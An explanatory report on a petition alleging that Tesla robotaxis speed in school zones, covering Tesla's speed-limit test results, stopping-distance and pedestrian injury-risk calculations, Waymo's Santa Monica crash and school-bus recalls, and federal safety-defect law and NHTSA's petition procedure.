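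The 652 tests also cover few places, because Tesla drove the same routes repeatedly. In the daytime results, school zones appear in only two of six blocks of figures, apparently one block for each city. The counts in those blocks fit 84 runs past two school zones on one route and 95 runs past three on the other. If that's right, Tesla tested the system at about five schools. Repeated runs past the same signs are good evidence of how the system handles those signs, but weak evidence of how it would handle others.

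Digital speed signs are a useful comparison because the number they show can change, so a car has to read it at that moment. The system passed 98 per cent of tests with these signs overall. It passed all 1,344 in one block of daytime results, but only 215 of 248, or 87 per cent, in another. Evidently the same software can do very well with changing signs in one city and worse in another. A good average across many cities therefore would not rule out a beacon or type of sign in Austin that the cars regularly miss.

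### From supervised cars to robotaxis

The failure rates from Brussels and Queensland should not be applied to the robotaxis, because the software versions probably differ and so do the signs. In Belgium and Australia, Tesla's system has to work on any road the car's owner chooses, while the robotaxis operate in a handful of American cities. Tesla could have its staff drive past every school in the service area, record the school-zone hours and correct the map by hand. That would be tedious but practical, because those areas have few enough schools, and it would remove much of the difficulty. Tesla hasn't said whether it does this.

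The kinds of failure seen in the supervised cars are a better guide to the robotaxis than the failure rates are. If the robotaxis still determine speed limits the way the supervised cars do, they could also read a sign and then discard it, or obey a school limit at the wrong time of day. A 2023 recall of the supervised software concerned, among other things, its response to changes in speed limits. Tesla has had more than three years since then to improve, but the Queensland and Brussels tests, both from 2026, suggest that at least the supervised version still has trouble.

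Depending on their driving profile, the robotaxis could speed more or less often than the Belgian car. If they use a more cautious profile than the Belgian car's Standard, they should speed less often where they have the right limit, but caution may not help much where they have the wrong one. Even Sloth, which is meant to keep the car at or below the limit, would allow it to pass a school at 35 mph if it mistakes the 20 mph school zone for a 35 mph street.

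The Flemish ministry responded to the Belgian test by saying that a driver must be ready to step in when the system makes an error. Zheng and his colleagues stepped in at most of the time-restricted limits they met. An unsupervised robotaxi has no driver to step in, so Tesla needs a much lower error rate for it than these tests found in its supervised cars.

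## How extra speed changes the danger to a child

A speeding car needs more road to stop, and if it still hits a child, the impact is harder. Both effects depend on the car's speed and brakes, so estimating them doesn't require knowing how Tesla's software works.

### Stopping distance

The distance a car needs to stop is:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here d is the stopping distance in metres, v is the car's speed in metres per second when the hazard appears, t is the time in seconds before the car starts to brake, and a is its deceleration in metres per second squared. The first term, vt, is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. The second, v²/(2a), is the braking distance. It grows with the square of the speed, so a car going 50 per cent faster needs 2.25 times the distance to brake.

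Suppose a child runs out in front of an automated car that takes 0.5 seconds to start braking and then slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. At 20 mph (8.94 m/s), the car covers 4.5 metres before it brakes and 5.7 metres while braking. It stops in about 10.2 metres, so it would just avoid hitting a child that far away.

At 30 mph (13.41 m/s) the same car covers 6.7 metres before it brakes, which leaves only 3.5 metres for braking. Its speed when it reaches the child is the square root of v² − 2as, where s is those 3.5 metres, or about 11.5 m/s (26 mph). The car slows by only 4 mph before the impact, and it would have needed 19.6 metres in total to stop.

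A longer reaction time makes this worse. A surprised human driver commonly takes between one and one and a half seconds to brake. The table gives the speed at which a car reaches a child 10.2 metres away, with the same brakes throughout:

| Time before braking | From 20 mph | From 25 mph | From 30 mph | From 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Stops just in time | 17 mph | 26 mph | 33 mph |
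| 1.0 seconds | 18 mph | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
| 1.5 seconds | 20 mph | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |

In most of the slower-reaction cases, the car reaches the child before it starts braking. The 35 mph column matters in Austin, where a robotaxi that missed a 20 mph school limit might be going that fast. The half-second reaction time is an assumption, since Tesla has not published one for its robotaxis. All the distances would be longer on a wet road.

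### Speed and injury

Researchers estimate the risk at each speed by reconstructing real crashes and comparing the speed at impact with what happened to the pedestrian. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) pooled 20 such studies from six countries. Fifteen dealt with deaths and covered 36,138 pedestrians, most of them from a single Japanese study. On average, each extra 1 km/h at impact raised the odds of death by 11 per cent.

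*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) is a better source for recent American vehicles. Monfort and Mueller, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, analysed 202 crashes in Michigan, California, New Jersey and Texas. They estimated the risk of death and the risk of "serious" injury, which includes deaths and any injury rated level 3 or higher on a six-level medical scale.

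| Risk | Death (Hussain and colleagues) | Death (Monfort and Mueller) | Serious injury or death (Monfort and Mueller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 23 mph | 31 mph | 15 mph |
| 50 per cent | 37 mph | 42 mph | 30 mph |

Estimates of the risk of death differ widely. Crash databases contain too many severe cases, because a pedestrian who is barely hurt may never appear in one, and a study that doesn't correct for this will overstate the risk. Only five of the 20 pooled studies made the correction, and Hussain and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. Monfort and Mueller corrected for the excess of severe cases, but their sample is small.

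Some sources still give much higher figures. In *Speeds of drivers in the presence of child pedestrians*, a summary of road safety research, Davis says 85 per cent of crashes at 50 km/h (31 mph) are likely to be fatal. The pooled curve gives roughly 30 per cent at that speed, and the American curve about 10 per cent.

In the worked example, the car going 30 mph hit the child at 26 mph. Monfort and Mueller's formula gives about a 35 per cent risk of serious injury or death at that speed for an adult of average age and a vehicle of average height. The risk rises to about 60 per cent at 33 mph, the impact speed for a car that had been going 35. At 26 mph, the risk of death alone is about 3 per cent by their formula and about 15 per cent by the pooled curve.

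### What is known about children

These figures may be too low for children. Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone under 16, because the danger from a tall front end depends on the pedestrian's height. Among adults, a higher front edge of the hood made serious injury more likely, especially at higher speeds. That edge was 75 cm high on the median car in their sample and 109 cm on the median pickup truck. An average American man is about 176 cm tall, so the car hits him in the thigh and the pickup in the lower chest. An average five-year-old is about 108 cm tall, so even the median car hits the child in the chest.

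Children's bodies also respond differently to an impact, so scaling down the adult results would be unreliable. Haus and Gabler (2019) noted in *Development of an Injury Risk Curve for Child Pedestrians in the U.S.* that little research had been published on the subject, and they set out to derive an injury risk curve from American crash data. They reported that vehicles killed 214 pedestrians under 15 in 2017.

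Jermakian's *Injuries to Child Pedestrians Admitted to an Urban Pediatric Trauma Center* reviewed 572 patients aged 18 and under. Eighty per cent had at least a moderate injury, most often to the legs (41 per cent) or the head (34 per cent). The study included only children hurt badly enough to go to hospital, so these percentages can't measure the risk to a child hit by a car at 20 or 30 mph.

### Whether lower limits work

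Most of the good evidence on lower speed limits comes from ordinary streets where the limit applies all day. Boston cut its default limit from 30 to 25 mph in 2017. According to a study that Monfort and Mueller cite, the number of vehicles exceeding 25 mph then fell by 3 per cent, but the number exceeding 35 mph fell by 29 per cent. The lower limit evidently discouraged the fastest drivers most, and they are the most dangerous. Monfort and Mueller also cite a review of 40 European cities with 30 km/h (19 mph) limits, where crashes, injuries and deaths all fell significantly.

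A Toronto study, *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, cites research on several continents that found larger drops in average speed, of 8 to 40 per cent, after limits fell from 60 to 50 km/h.

It is less clear how well these results apply to school zones. Drivers may forget a school limit because it applies for an hour or two at a time, but a flashing beacon and a crossing guard may make them more careful than an ordinary sign would. Davis found little evidence that drivers slow down when children are present.

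Whether a robotaxi obeys speed limits depends partly on its design. If its maker programs it to obey every limit it detects, a school limit should slow it more reliably than it slows human drivers, provided the car detects that the limit is in force.

### The Santa Monica crash

The Tesla file records no crashes, so the closest real case involves Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. At about 8:30 a.m. on Friday 23 January 2026, one of its driverless cars hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

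The fullest neutral account is a preliminary one from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and was driving north at 17 mph with no passengers. The girl got out of the fifth of five cars queuing in the opposite lane, went round the front of it and ran across the road from behind a large Chevrolet SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her with the right side of its front end. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

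A Waymo employee in Michigan called 911. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, although Santa Monica police told Axios there were no injuries (*Robot vs. human*, 2026).

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the lower impact speed demonstrated its system's safety benefit. The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no impact speed.

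By the formula, the 14 mph figure implies that the human starts braking about 0.3 seconds after the Waymo did, if both brake at 7 m/s². That difference is modest and believable, so the calculation is plausible, though limited.

### Would a careful driver have been going slower?

The main objection is that the comparison starts too late. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful and competent driver would have responded to the school drop-off before any child ran out. He thinks Waymo relied on something like its NIEON model, which represents an unimpaired driver already watching the hazard. Such a model measures how quickly the driver reacts once the child is visible, but it doesn't account for a driver who had already slowed down because of the queue of cars and the children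 nearby.

If the Waymo took 0.5 seconds to start braking and a human would have taken 0.8, then by the same formula a human driving at 13 mph instead of 17 would have stopped before reaching the girl. Driving 4 mph slower would therefore have protected her more than the Waymo's faster reaction did.

The Waymo itself would also have stopped in time from 15 mph. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more distance (17² − 6² = 253) than stopping from 15 mph (15² = 225). This holds for any reaction time and braking force, provided both are the same in each case. The comparison relies on Waymo's rounded speeds and assumes the car would have been in the same place when the girl appeared.

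Davis's evidence suggests that many human drivers would not have been so careful. Waymo may be right that its car did better than a typical attentive driver at 17 mph. Koopman applies a higher standard, which seems right for a company that can decide in advance how its whole fleet behaves near schools.

Waymo has since worked with the Dutch university TU Delft to develop a model that could address the objection. Waymo (2026) says this "Reference Driver", or ReD, can also simulate a competent driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Waymo appears not to have published what ReD would have done in Santa Monica. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the company should release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

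### Was the Waymo speeding?

The car was going 17 mph, under the 25 mph limit where the crash happened. But a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, and Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, concludes that the car was probably over that lower limit moments before the crash.

That is possible, but the published figures don't establish it. With a half-second reaction and hard braking, the car would have been about 24 feet from the girl when she appeared. Ordinary acceleration would be enough to take it from 15 to 17 mph in the 16 feet before that point. Newton also writes that the NTSB found no evidence of speeding, but the NTSB's preliminary account makes no finding either way. The car's speed record should show how fast it was going.

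### The federal investigations

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001, on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 Waymo vehicles. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026) lists what the agency will examine, including whether the car that struck the child was driving cautiously enough for the time of day and the children nearby, and what it did after the impact. The agency will also examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to posted limits. NHTSA was therefore already studying school-zone speeds at one robotaxi company when the Tesla petition arrived.

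Neither federal investigation appears to have finished. The NTSB was still investigating all aspects of the crash when it released its preliminary account on 3 March, and it appears not to have announced a probable cause since. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story of 9 November mainly about Waymo's conduct near school buses, mentioned the NHTSA investigation but reported no result.

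### Can quick reactions make up for extra speed?

Waymo's comparison suggests a possible defence of a speeding robotaxi. An automated car is never distracted by a phone and can brake sooner than a person, so perhaps it can drive somewhat faster and be just as safe.

The formula partly supports this. A human who drives at 20 mph and takes 1.5 seconds to start braking needs 19.1 metres to stop. An automated car that takes 0.5 seconds can stop in the same distance from just under 30 mph. If the human is more alert and takes one second, the automated car can match their stopping distance only up to about 25 mph.

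The automated car's advantage is too small to make up for missing a school zone on a 35 mph street. At 35 mph, the car needs 25.3 metres to stop. It would hit a child 19.1 metres away at about 21 mph, while the human driver who is slower to react would just stop in time from 20 mph.

Even when two cars have the same stopping distance, the faster one is more dangerous to a child who runs out close by. If the child is 10.2 metres ahead, a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking hits the child at 20 mph, while an automated car that was travelling at just under 30 mph hits at about 25 mph. The two cars reach the child at the same speed only if the child is at least 13.4 metres away, which gives the human time to start braking.

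Extra speed also gives a child who has misjudged a gap in traffic less time to get out of the way. A car 100 feet away arrives in 3.4 seconds at 20 mph but in 2.3 seconds at 30 mph. Faster braking software can make up for that lost time only if the car has already seen the child and begun to slow.

An automated car doesn't have to speed to benefit from its quick reactions. At 20 mph it stops in 10.2 metres, almost 9 metres less than a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. At 30 mph it loses that whole advantage over a human driving at 20 mph.

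## When a traffic violation counts as a safety defect

NHTSA does not enforce speed limits. It can order a recall of robotaxis that speed past schools only if the speeding amounts to a safety defect under federal law. Congress passed that law in 1966, when every car had a human driver.

### The statutory definitions

The legal test is whether a vehicle has a defect and whether that defect relates to safety. Under the current definitions, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, a "defect" includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. This is circular, but the word "performance" means that a car can be defective in how it behaves even if every part matches the design.

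"Motor vehicle safety" means performance that protects the public against an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury in them. Neither definition requires a crash or mentions traffic law.

Courts worked out most of the details of what counts as a safety defect in disputes between the government and General Motors (GM) in the 1970s and 1980s. The main rulings came from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and lawyers refer to most of them by the car part that failed.

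### How many failures make a defect

The *Wheels* case involved about 200,000 GM pickup trucks from the early 1960s, whose disc wheels sometimes broke. In 1968 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wrote to the regulator about one accident in which a broken wheel had led to an injury. GM then found 53 failures in its records, and the government eventually collected statements from 160 owners who reported 436 failures. GM blamed the owners for overloading their trucks with heavy campers.

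In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the D.C. Circuit held that a vehicle has a defect if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse that a manufacturer could foresee, but the definition excludes failures from age and wear. The court rejected the government's argument that a large number of failures was a defect whatever the cause. It also rejected GM's argument for counting only failures in trucks that owners had used as the manual specified.

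The government doesn't have to show why a part failed if the part was meant to last as long as the vehicle. The manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that owners abused the part in ways the company could not have foreseen. GM had raised a real dispute on that point, so the court overturned the early ruling in the government's favor.

A "significant" number of failures is any number that is more than trivial, even if only a small share of the vehicles fail, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987). Once the government shows a significant number of failures, the court presumes a defect and the manufacturer must rebut it. In guidance on automated safety technology, NHTSA (2016) lists other considerations from the *Wheels* case: how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, how much safe driving depends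 on the part, and how severe the harm is.

GM nevertheless won the 1987 case, known as *X-Cars*, and won the appeal in the D.C. Circuit, *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988). The government had alleged that the rear brakes of some compact cars locked too early and made them skid. But any car can skid if its driver brakes hard on a wet road, so reports of skidding did not show that these cars were worse than others. NHTSA cites the appeal for the principle that whether a vehicle is defective may depend on how its failure rate compares with that of its peers. Tesla could make a similar argument about speeding, which is also common in other cars.

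### When a risk is unreasonable

In the *Carburetors* case, GM admitted the defect but denied that it made the cars unreasonably dangerous. A badly fitted carburetor plug could come loose, spilling gasoline and starting a fire under the hood. GM knew of 665 fires. By the time of the lawsuit, the cars were about ten years old, and GM's analyst predicted no more than three further injuries.

In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the D.C. Circuit judges assumed that GM's forecast was right and still ruled against the company. They wrote that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries from this carburettor was "unreasonably large", because the law was meant to prevent serious injuries before they happened. They added that drivers' good luck and quick reactions in past fires might not continue.

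About seven years before the ruling, the regulator considered ordering GM to notify owners but decided against it because GM predicted that failures would fall sharply. The prediction was badly wrong, and NHTSA issued the order in 1974.

The D.C. Circuit had reached a similar result earlier in 1977 in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (*Pitman Arms*), which concerned a steering part that caused the driver to lose control when it broke. An expert witness predicted only two future injuries, but the majority ruled for the government without requiring a trial. Judge Leventhal, who had written the *Wheels* opinion, disagreed and wanted a trial.

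Under these rulings, a defect can exist without a crash. A court can look at past failures to decide whether there is a defect, even if they hurt no one, as when a wheel breaks in an empty parking lot. The court decides whether the defect relates to safety by asking what is likely to happen if nobody fixes it.

The rulings don't make every small risk unreasonable. An engine fire or a loss of steering is always an emergency, whereas most cars that speed past a school cause no accident. The *Carburetors* judges also limited their remark about small numbers to "the context of this case", in which GM had admitted the defect. A court might therefore want stronger evidence that a speeding robotaxi is dangerous.

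### Software and automated vehicles

NHTSA's 2016 guidance applies these principles to software. The agency considers software, including updates, to be motor vehicle equipment, so a programming error can be a defect, just like a cracked wheel. It also claims the power to order recalls of fully self-driving vehicles even if no federal standard covers the technology.

NHTSA considers a software hazard a defect if engineers know its cause, even if the software has never failed on the road. For example, if Tesla's engineers found that the code discarded the school-zone limit every time a car stopped for a passenger, NHTSA would not need to count how many cars had sped as a result. If nobody knew the cause, the agency would have to rely on the cars' driving records.

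NHTSA also considers how likely a hazard is, how often it might occur and how severe it would be. It gives low frequency less weight when the hazard is substantial, such as fire or stalling. But it accepts that manufacturers don't have to build vehicles that never fail, so a single missed school sign in thousands of trips might not count as a safety defect.

The guidance is not binding, and NHTSA can revise it without notice. A court could reject the view that a known software fault is a defect before any car has failed. *Carburetors* only partly supports that view, because hundreds of cars in that case had already caught fire.

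### State speed limits and federal defects

States and cities set speed limits and police enforce them against drivers, while NHTSA regulates vehicles. These roles are easy to separate when a human drives. A car that can travel at 35 mph in a 20 mph school zone isn't defective, because the driver chooses the speed. The *Wheels* judges treated bad driving as something manufacturers had to expect, and wrote that the law protected more than just drivers who "fastidiously observed speed limits".

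When an ADS drives, its choice of speed is part of the vehicle's performance, so a traffic violation that would earn a person a ticket can be evidence of a defect.

A traffic violation is only evidence of a safety defect, because a violation need not create an unreasonable risk. A robotaxi doing 41 mph on an empty road with a 40 mph limit has broken the law but hardly endangered anyone. A car can also drive dangerously while obeying the limit, and NHTSA is examining that possibility in the Santa Monica crash.

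Speed limits are still a useful measure of safe driving because other people rely on them. A parent judging a gap in traffic outside a school expects the cars to be going about 20 mph. Unlike a general duty of caution, a limit also gives NHTSA a number to compare with the car's speed.

One objection to treating every traffic violation as a defect is that NHTSA would be enforcing local traffic codes. School-zone rules vary from city to city, so the same software could drive legally in Dallas and illegally in Miami. The agency can avoid most of this problem by asking whether the violations show a dangerous weakness in the software, rather than punishing each one.

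State and federal law can also apply to the same event. According to govinfo, a federal safety standard prevents states from setting a different standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. No federal standard requires a car to obey speed limits, so a city can enforce its school-zone speed limit while NHTSA considers a recall.

No court appears to have decided whether traffic violations by an ADS are a safety defect. The closest precedents are recalls that companies filed themselves and NHTSA investigations. They show what the agency will pursue and what manufacturers have accepted, but they don't bind a judge.

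### Tesla's recalls and the 2025 investigation

| Case | Behaviour | Vehicles | Harm recorded | Remedy | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla recall, 2022 | Rolling through stop signs | 53,822 | None | Update that disabled the feature | It ended the feature, but incomplete stops were also part of the 2023 recall |
| Tesla recall, 2023 | Breaking rules at junctions and responding poorly to changes in speed limits | 362,758 | No known injuries or deaths; 18 possibly related warranty claims | Software update | Doubtful, since reports of traffic violations continued |
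| NHTSA investigation of Tesla, opened October 2025 | Running red lights and entering the wrong lane | About 2.88 million | 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries at opening | None yet | Not applicable |
| Waymo recall, December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | No collisions; 12 citations | Software update | Violations continued, and NHTSA is reviewing the fix |

The 2022 recall is the best precedent for speeding by design. Tesla had programmed its supervised software to roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The car did this only on slower roads and when it detected no other moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Human drivers often do the same, and Tesla knew of no crash the feature had caused. Tesla still filed a recall and switched the feature off after meetings with NHTSA.

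The 2023 recall was more similar to the school-zone allegation. Tesla's report to NHTSA described software that could break local traffic laws or customs in several situations, including in zones with variable speed limits. The car might not adjust enough when the posted limit changed, or might not properly account for a driver's choice to exceed it. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but filed the recall.

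A human was supposed to be supervising in both cases, but NHTSA did not treat that as enough to rule out a defect. It warned in its 2016 guidance that a system may be unreasonably dangerous if it does not account for a distracted driver having to take over. The argument for a recall is stronger for a robotaxi, which has no driver to take over.

It is hard to judge how well the 2023 remedy worked, because Tesla has replaced the software many times since. The Belgian and Australian tests were on foreign roads, so they can't show whether the original American fault remained.

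The investigation that NHTSA announced on 9 October 2025 is wider than either recall. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, describes it as a preliminary evaluation. The number of reports grew from 58 at the start to about 80 by early December 2025. NHTSA appears not to have announced a result by 5 December 2026.

That investigation confirms that NHTSA will treat a pattern of traffic violations as a possible defect. But several of those violations ended in crashes, so the investigation is a weaker guide to how the agency would handle violations that have hurt nobody. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a better guide to those cases.

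### Waymo and the school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too soon.

Waymo reported the defect and explained its cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking certain vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

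On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It paused, drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and passed the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency had one media report of the incident, which involved no crash or injury. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

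In a letter that reached NHTSA, the Austin school district soon reported 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating at times when children were commonly being picked up, according to GovTech. Claims Journal reported that in one of these incidents, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations. Waymo refused to suspend its service because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

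Five of the Austin incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. They are weaker evidence against the fix than they appear, because some of the five cars may not have had it yet. Waymo installed it gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the district's letter was dated 20 November.

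On 3 December, NHTSA asked for more information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It called the behaviour an "alleged defect" and expressed concern that breaking school bus laws might increase the risk of a crash. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let it calculate a violation rate. The Tesla petition file has no equivalent number for school zones.

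Waymo's safety board had decided on a recall the day before. The board had considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but evidently did not think this made a recall unnecessary. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It owned all the cars and had already updated them, so it had no other owners to notify and no repairs left to schedule. But the filing recorded a defect and a remedy that NHTSA could later check.

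The violations continued, and the Austin district knew of 20 by early January 2026, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). The next well-documented case, on 12 January, had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students on East Oltorf Street. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

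Five other vehicles passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo. The Waymo did better than those drivers until it received the wrong answer. The NTSB is investigating this case and similar ones in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. It does not appear to have announced a probable cause yet.

The January case shows that a recall can fix one fault without ending the dangerous behaviour. Waymo may well have corrected the software that made its cars move too readily to clear the road, but the wrong answer from Michigan had the same result. Under *Wheels*, the government can prove a defect from performance without identifying the cause, so Waymo might not avoid a defect finding by showing that the later violations had a new cause. In its information request, NHTSA also defined the system to include equipment and data outside the car and asked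 specifically about remote assistance.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query replaced the earlier evaluation, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article by Bot Mutiny, a site that reports on failures of automated systems. NHTSA had found "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix.

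That timing shows that the fix did not end the violations, but the fix may still have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, whereas the period afterwards covered most of a school year and the start of another. Suppose there were 20 violations in the two months before the fix and 24 in the next eight months of school. Most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three. The actual total is not public, so nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation with the real figures.

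Bot Mutiny reported that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That would be encouraging, since schools were open for much of the period, though some violations may have gone unpunished because a citation requires someone to record and pursue the violation.

By June 2026, recalls over how automated cars drive were no longer unusual. That month Waymo also issued one unrelated to schools, recalling nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

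### Applying the test to Tesla's robotaxis

The school-zone allegation clearly concerns the vehicle's performance, because NHTSA's review covers only cars with the automated driving system engaged. It is harder to determine whether the cars have failed often enough to show a defect and whether the resulting risk is unreasonable.

Three videos are too few to establish a significant number of failures, particularly when nobody has publicly confirmed the speeds or the limits, but they may be enough to justify looking further. The *Wheels* investigation began with a letter about one accident, and the Waymo evaluation began with one media report. In both cases, the regulator found many more incidents once it looked.

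NHTSA has less reason to assume many unseen incidents in Tesla's case. When the agency opened its school bus evaluation, Waymo's cars were driving about as many miles each week as Tesla's robotaxis had driven in total without a driver by the end of September 2026. But if the three Tesla videos are genuine, the violation rate could be high, because they came from a small amount of driving.

The cause of the speeding could matter more than the number of violations. If Tesla has set its robotaxis to exceed school-zone limits to keep up with traffic, every car with that setting has the same problem. That would closely resemble the rolling-stop feature, and NHTSA would not need a long list of violations under its guidance. A single wrong entry in a map would be a narrower fault.

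How far a car exceeds the limit also matters. A car that briefly does 22 mph in a 20 mph zone adds little danger, and a court would probably not call that risk unreasonable. At a steady 35 mph, a car needs about two and a half times the distance to stop, even with an automated system's quick reactions. If several cars repeatedly drove that fast while children were arriving, NHTSA would have a strong case for a defect.

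Tesla could reply that its cars have not hurt anyone in a school zone. *Carburetors* makes that a weak defence against a proven fault, but NHTSA would still need to show that harm was likely. For a hypothetical forecast, suppose 500 robotaxis each pass through four active school zones a day, 180 days a year, and speed on 10 per cent of those passes. That would be 36,000 speeding passes a year out of 360,000.

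Suppose also that on one pass in 100,000 a child runs out at a distance where a car at the legal speed would stop in time but the speeding car would not. That gives an expected 0.36 extra collisions a year, or about one every three years. With 10,000 cars, it would be about seven a year. Tesla could call 0.36 a year negligible, but GM's forecast in *Carburetors* was also small, and Tesla's fleet is growing, whereas GM's old cars were disappearing from the roads.

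Human drivers speed near schools too, and Tesla could argue that a robotaxi that speeds less often than they do makes the street safer. This argument deserves some weight because the law prohibits only unreasonable risk. *X-Cars* also shows that a manufacturer can win when its cars are no worse than their peers. But that case compared cars with other cars, and a robotaxi's natural peers include other companies' robotaxis, which might obey the limit much more reliably.

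The earlier recalls also count against this defence. Human drivers often roll through stop signs and illegally pass school buses, yet Tesla and Waymo both filed recalls when their software did the same. The *Wheels* judges wanted a common-sense balance between safety and cost, and slowing down for a school zone delays a robotaxi's passengers by only seconds. If the cars regularly speed there by a wide margin, Tesla would struggle to justify the extra danger by pointing to human drivers who also break the law.

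## How the regulator decides a defect petition

The law gives NHTSA more freedom in deciding whether to investigate Tesla's robotaxis than a petitioner might expect.

### Filing and review

Congress created the petition procedure in 1974. Under section 30162 of title 49, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Petitions by interested persons for standards and enforcement* (2009), any interested person may ask for a proceeding on an alleged defect. The petitioner doesn't need to own one of the vehicles or have been hurt by one. The petition must state facts that the petitioner claims make an order necessary, and briefly describe that order, which in a defect case is a recall order.

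NHTSA's rules, in Part 552 of the Code of Federal Regulations, also require a petition to be in English, have the word "Petition" in its heading, and give the petitioner's name and address. NHTSA treats a letter that does not meet all of these requirements as ordinary correspondence, which has no 120-day deadline. The school-zone petitioner, whom one news report called anonymous, therefore presumably gave NHTSA a name that has not been made public.

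NHTSA staff then carry out a technical review. They can rely on the petition and information the agency already has, or collect more. They can also hold a public meeting, where interested people may present evidence but nobody may cross-examine witnesses.

After the review, NHTSA grants or denies the petition. It can deny a petition backed by good evidence, because its rules let it consider "appropriate factors", which may include its resources, its priorities and its chances of winning a lawsuit over any resulting order.

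Each of these factors could count against the school-zone petition even if the videos are genuine. NHTSA already has a much larger investigation open into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving, and it is also auditing the Cybercab's certification. It may prefer to assign its investigators to cases with injuries. A lawsuit would also be risky, because no court appears to have decided whether a driverless car's traffic violations are a safety defect. But NHTSA is already studying how Waymo's cars behave near schools, so it evidently considers the subject worth some time.

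### A denial based on vehicle data

NHTSA can do a lot of work before it decides a petition, as it did in its review of sudden acceleration in Teslas. In September 2019 Brian Sparks wrote to the agency about 110 alleged incidents, but NHTSA did not accept the letter as a petition because it lacked a name and address. Sparks submitted a valid petition on 19 December 2019 and kept adding to it. In the final version, he cited 232 complaints, 203 of which reported crashes, and argued that so many complaints indicated a systemic malfunction.

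The investigators asked Tesla for crash data and service histories. According to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), they examined 217 crashes and had recorded data or video for 118 of them. In 97 per cent of the sudden-acceleration crashes they reviewed, the accelerator was at least 85 per cent of the way down, and in 90 per cent the driver never braked. The investigators concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

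One theory behind the petition was that a faulty switch could make the brake pedal act as an accelerator. The technical paper that argued this relied on a crash report from Tesla's reporting service, which had mistakenly reversed the acceleration figures, so the car appeared to slow down when it was speeding up.

NHTSA denied the petition because an investigation was unlikely to lead to a recall order. It said it could still act if it received new information. Although the evidence largely cleared the cars, NHTSA decided only that an investigation wasn't warranted.

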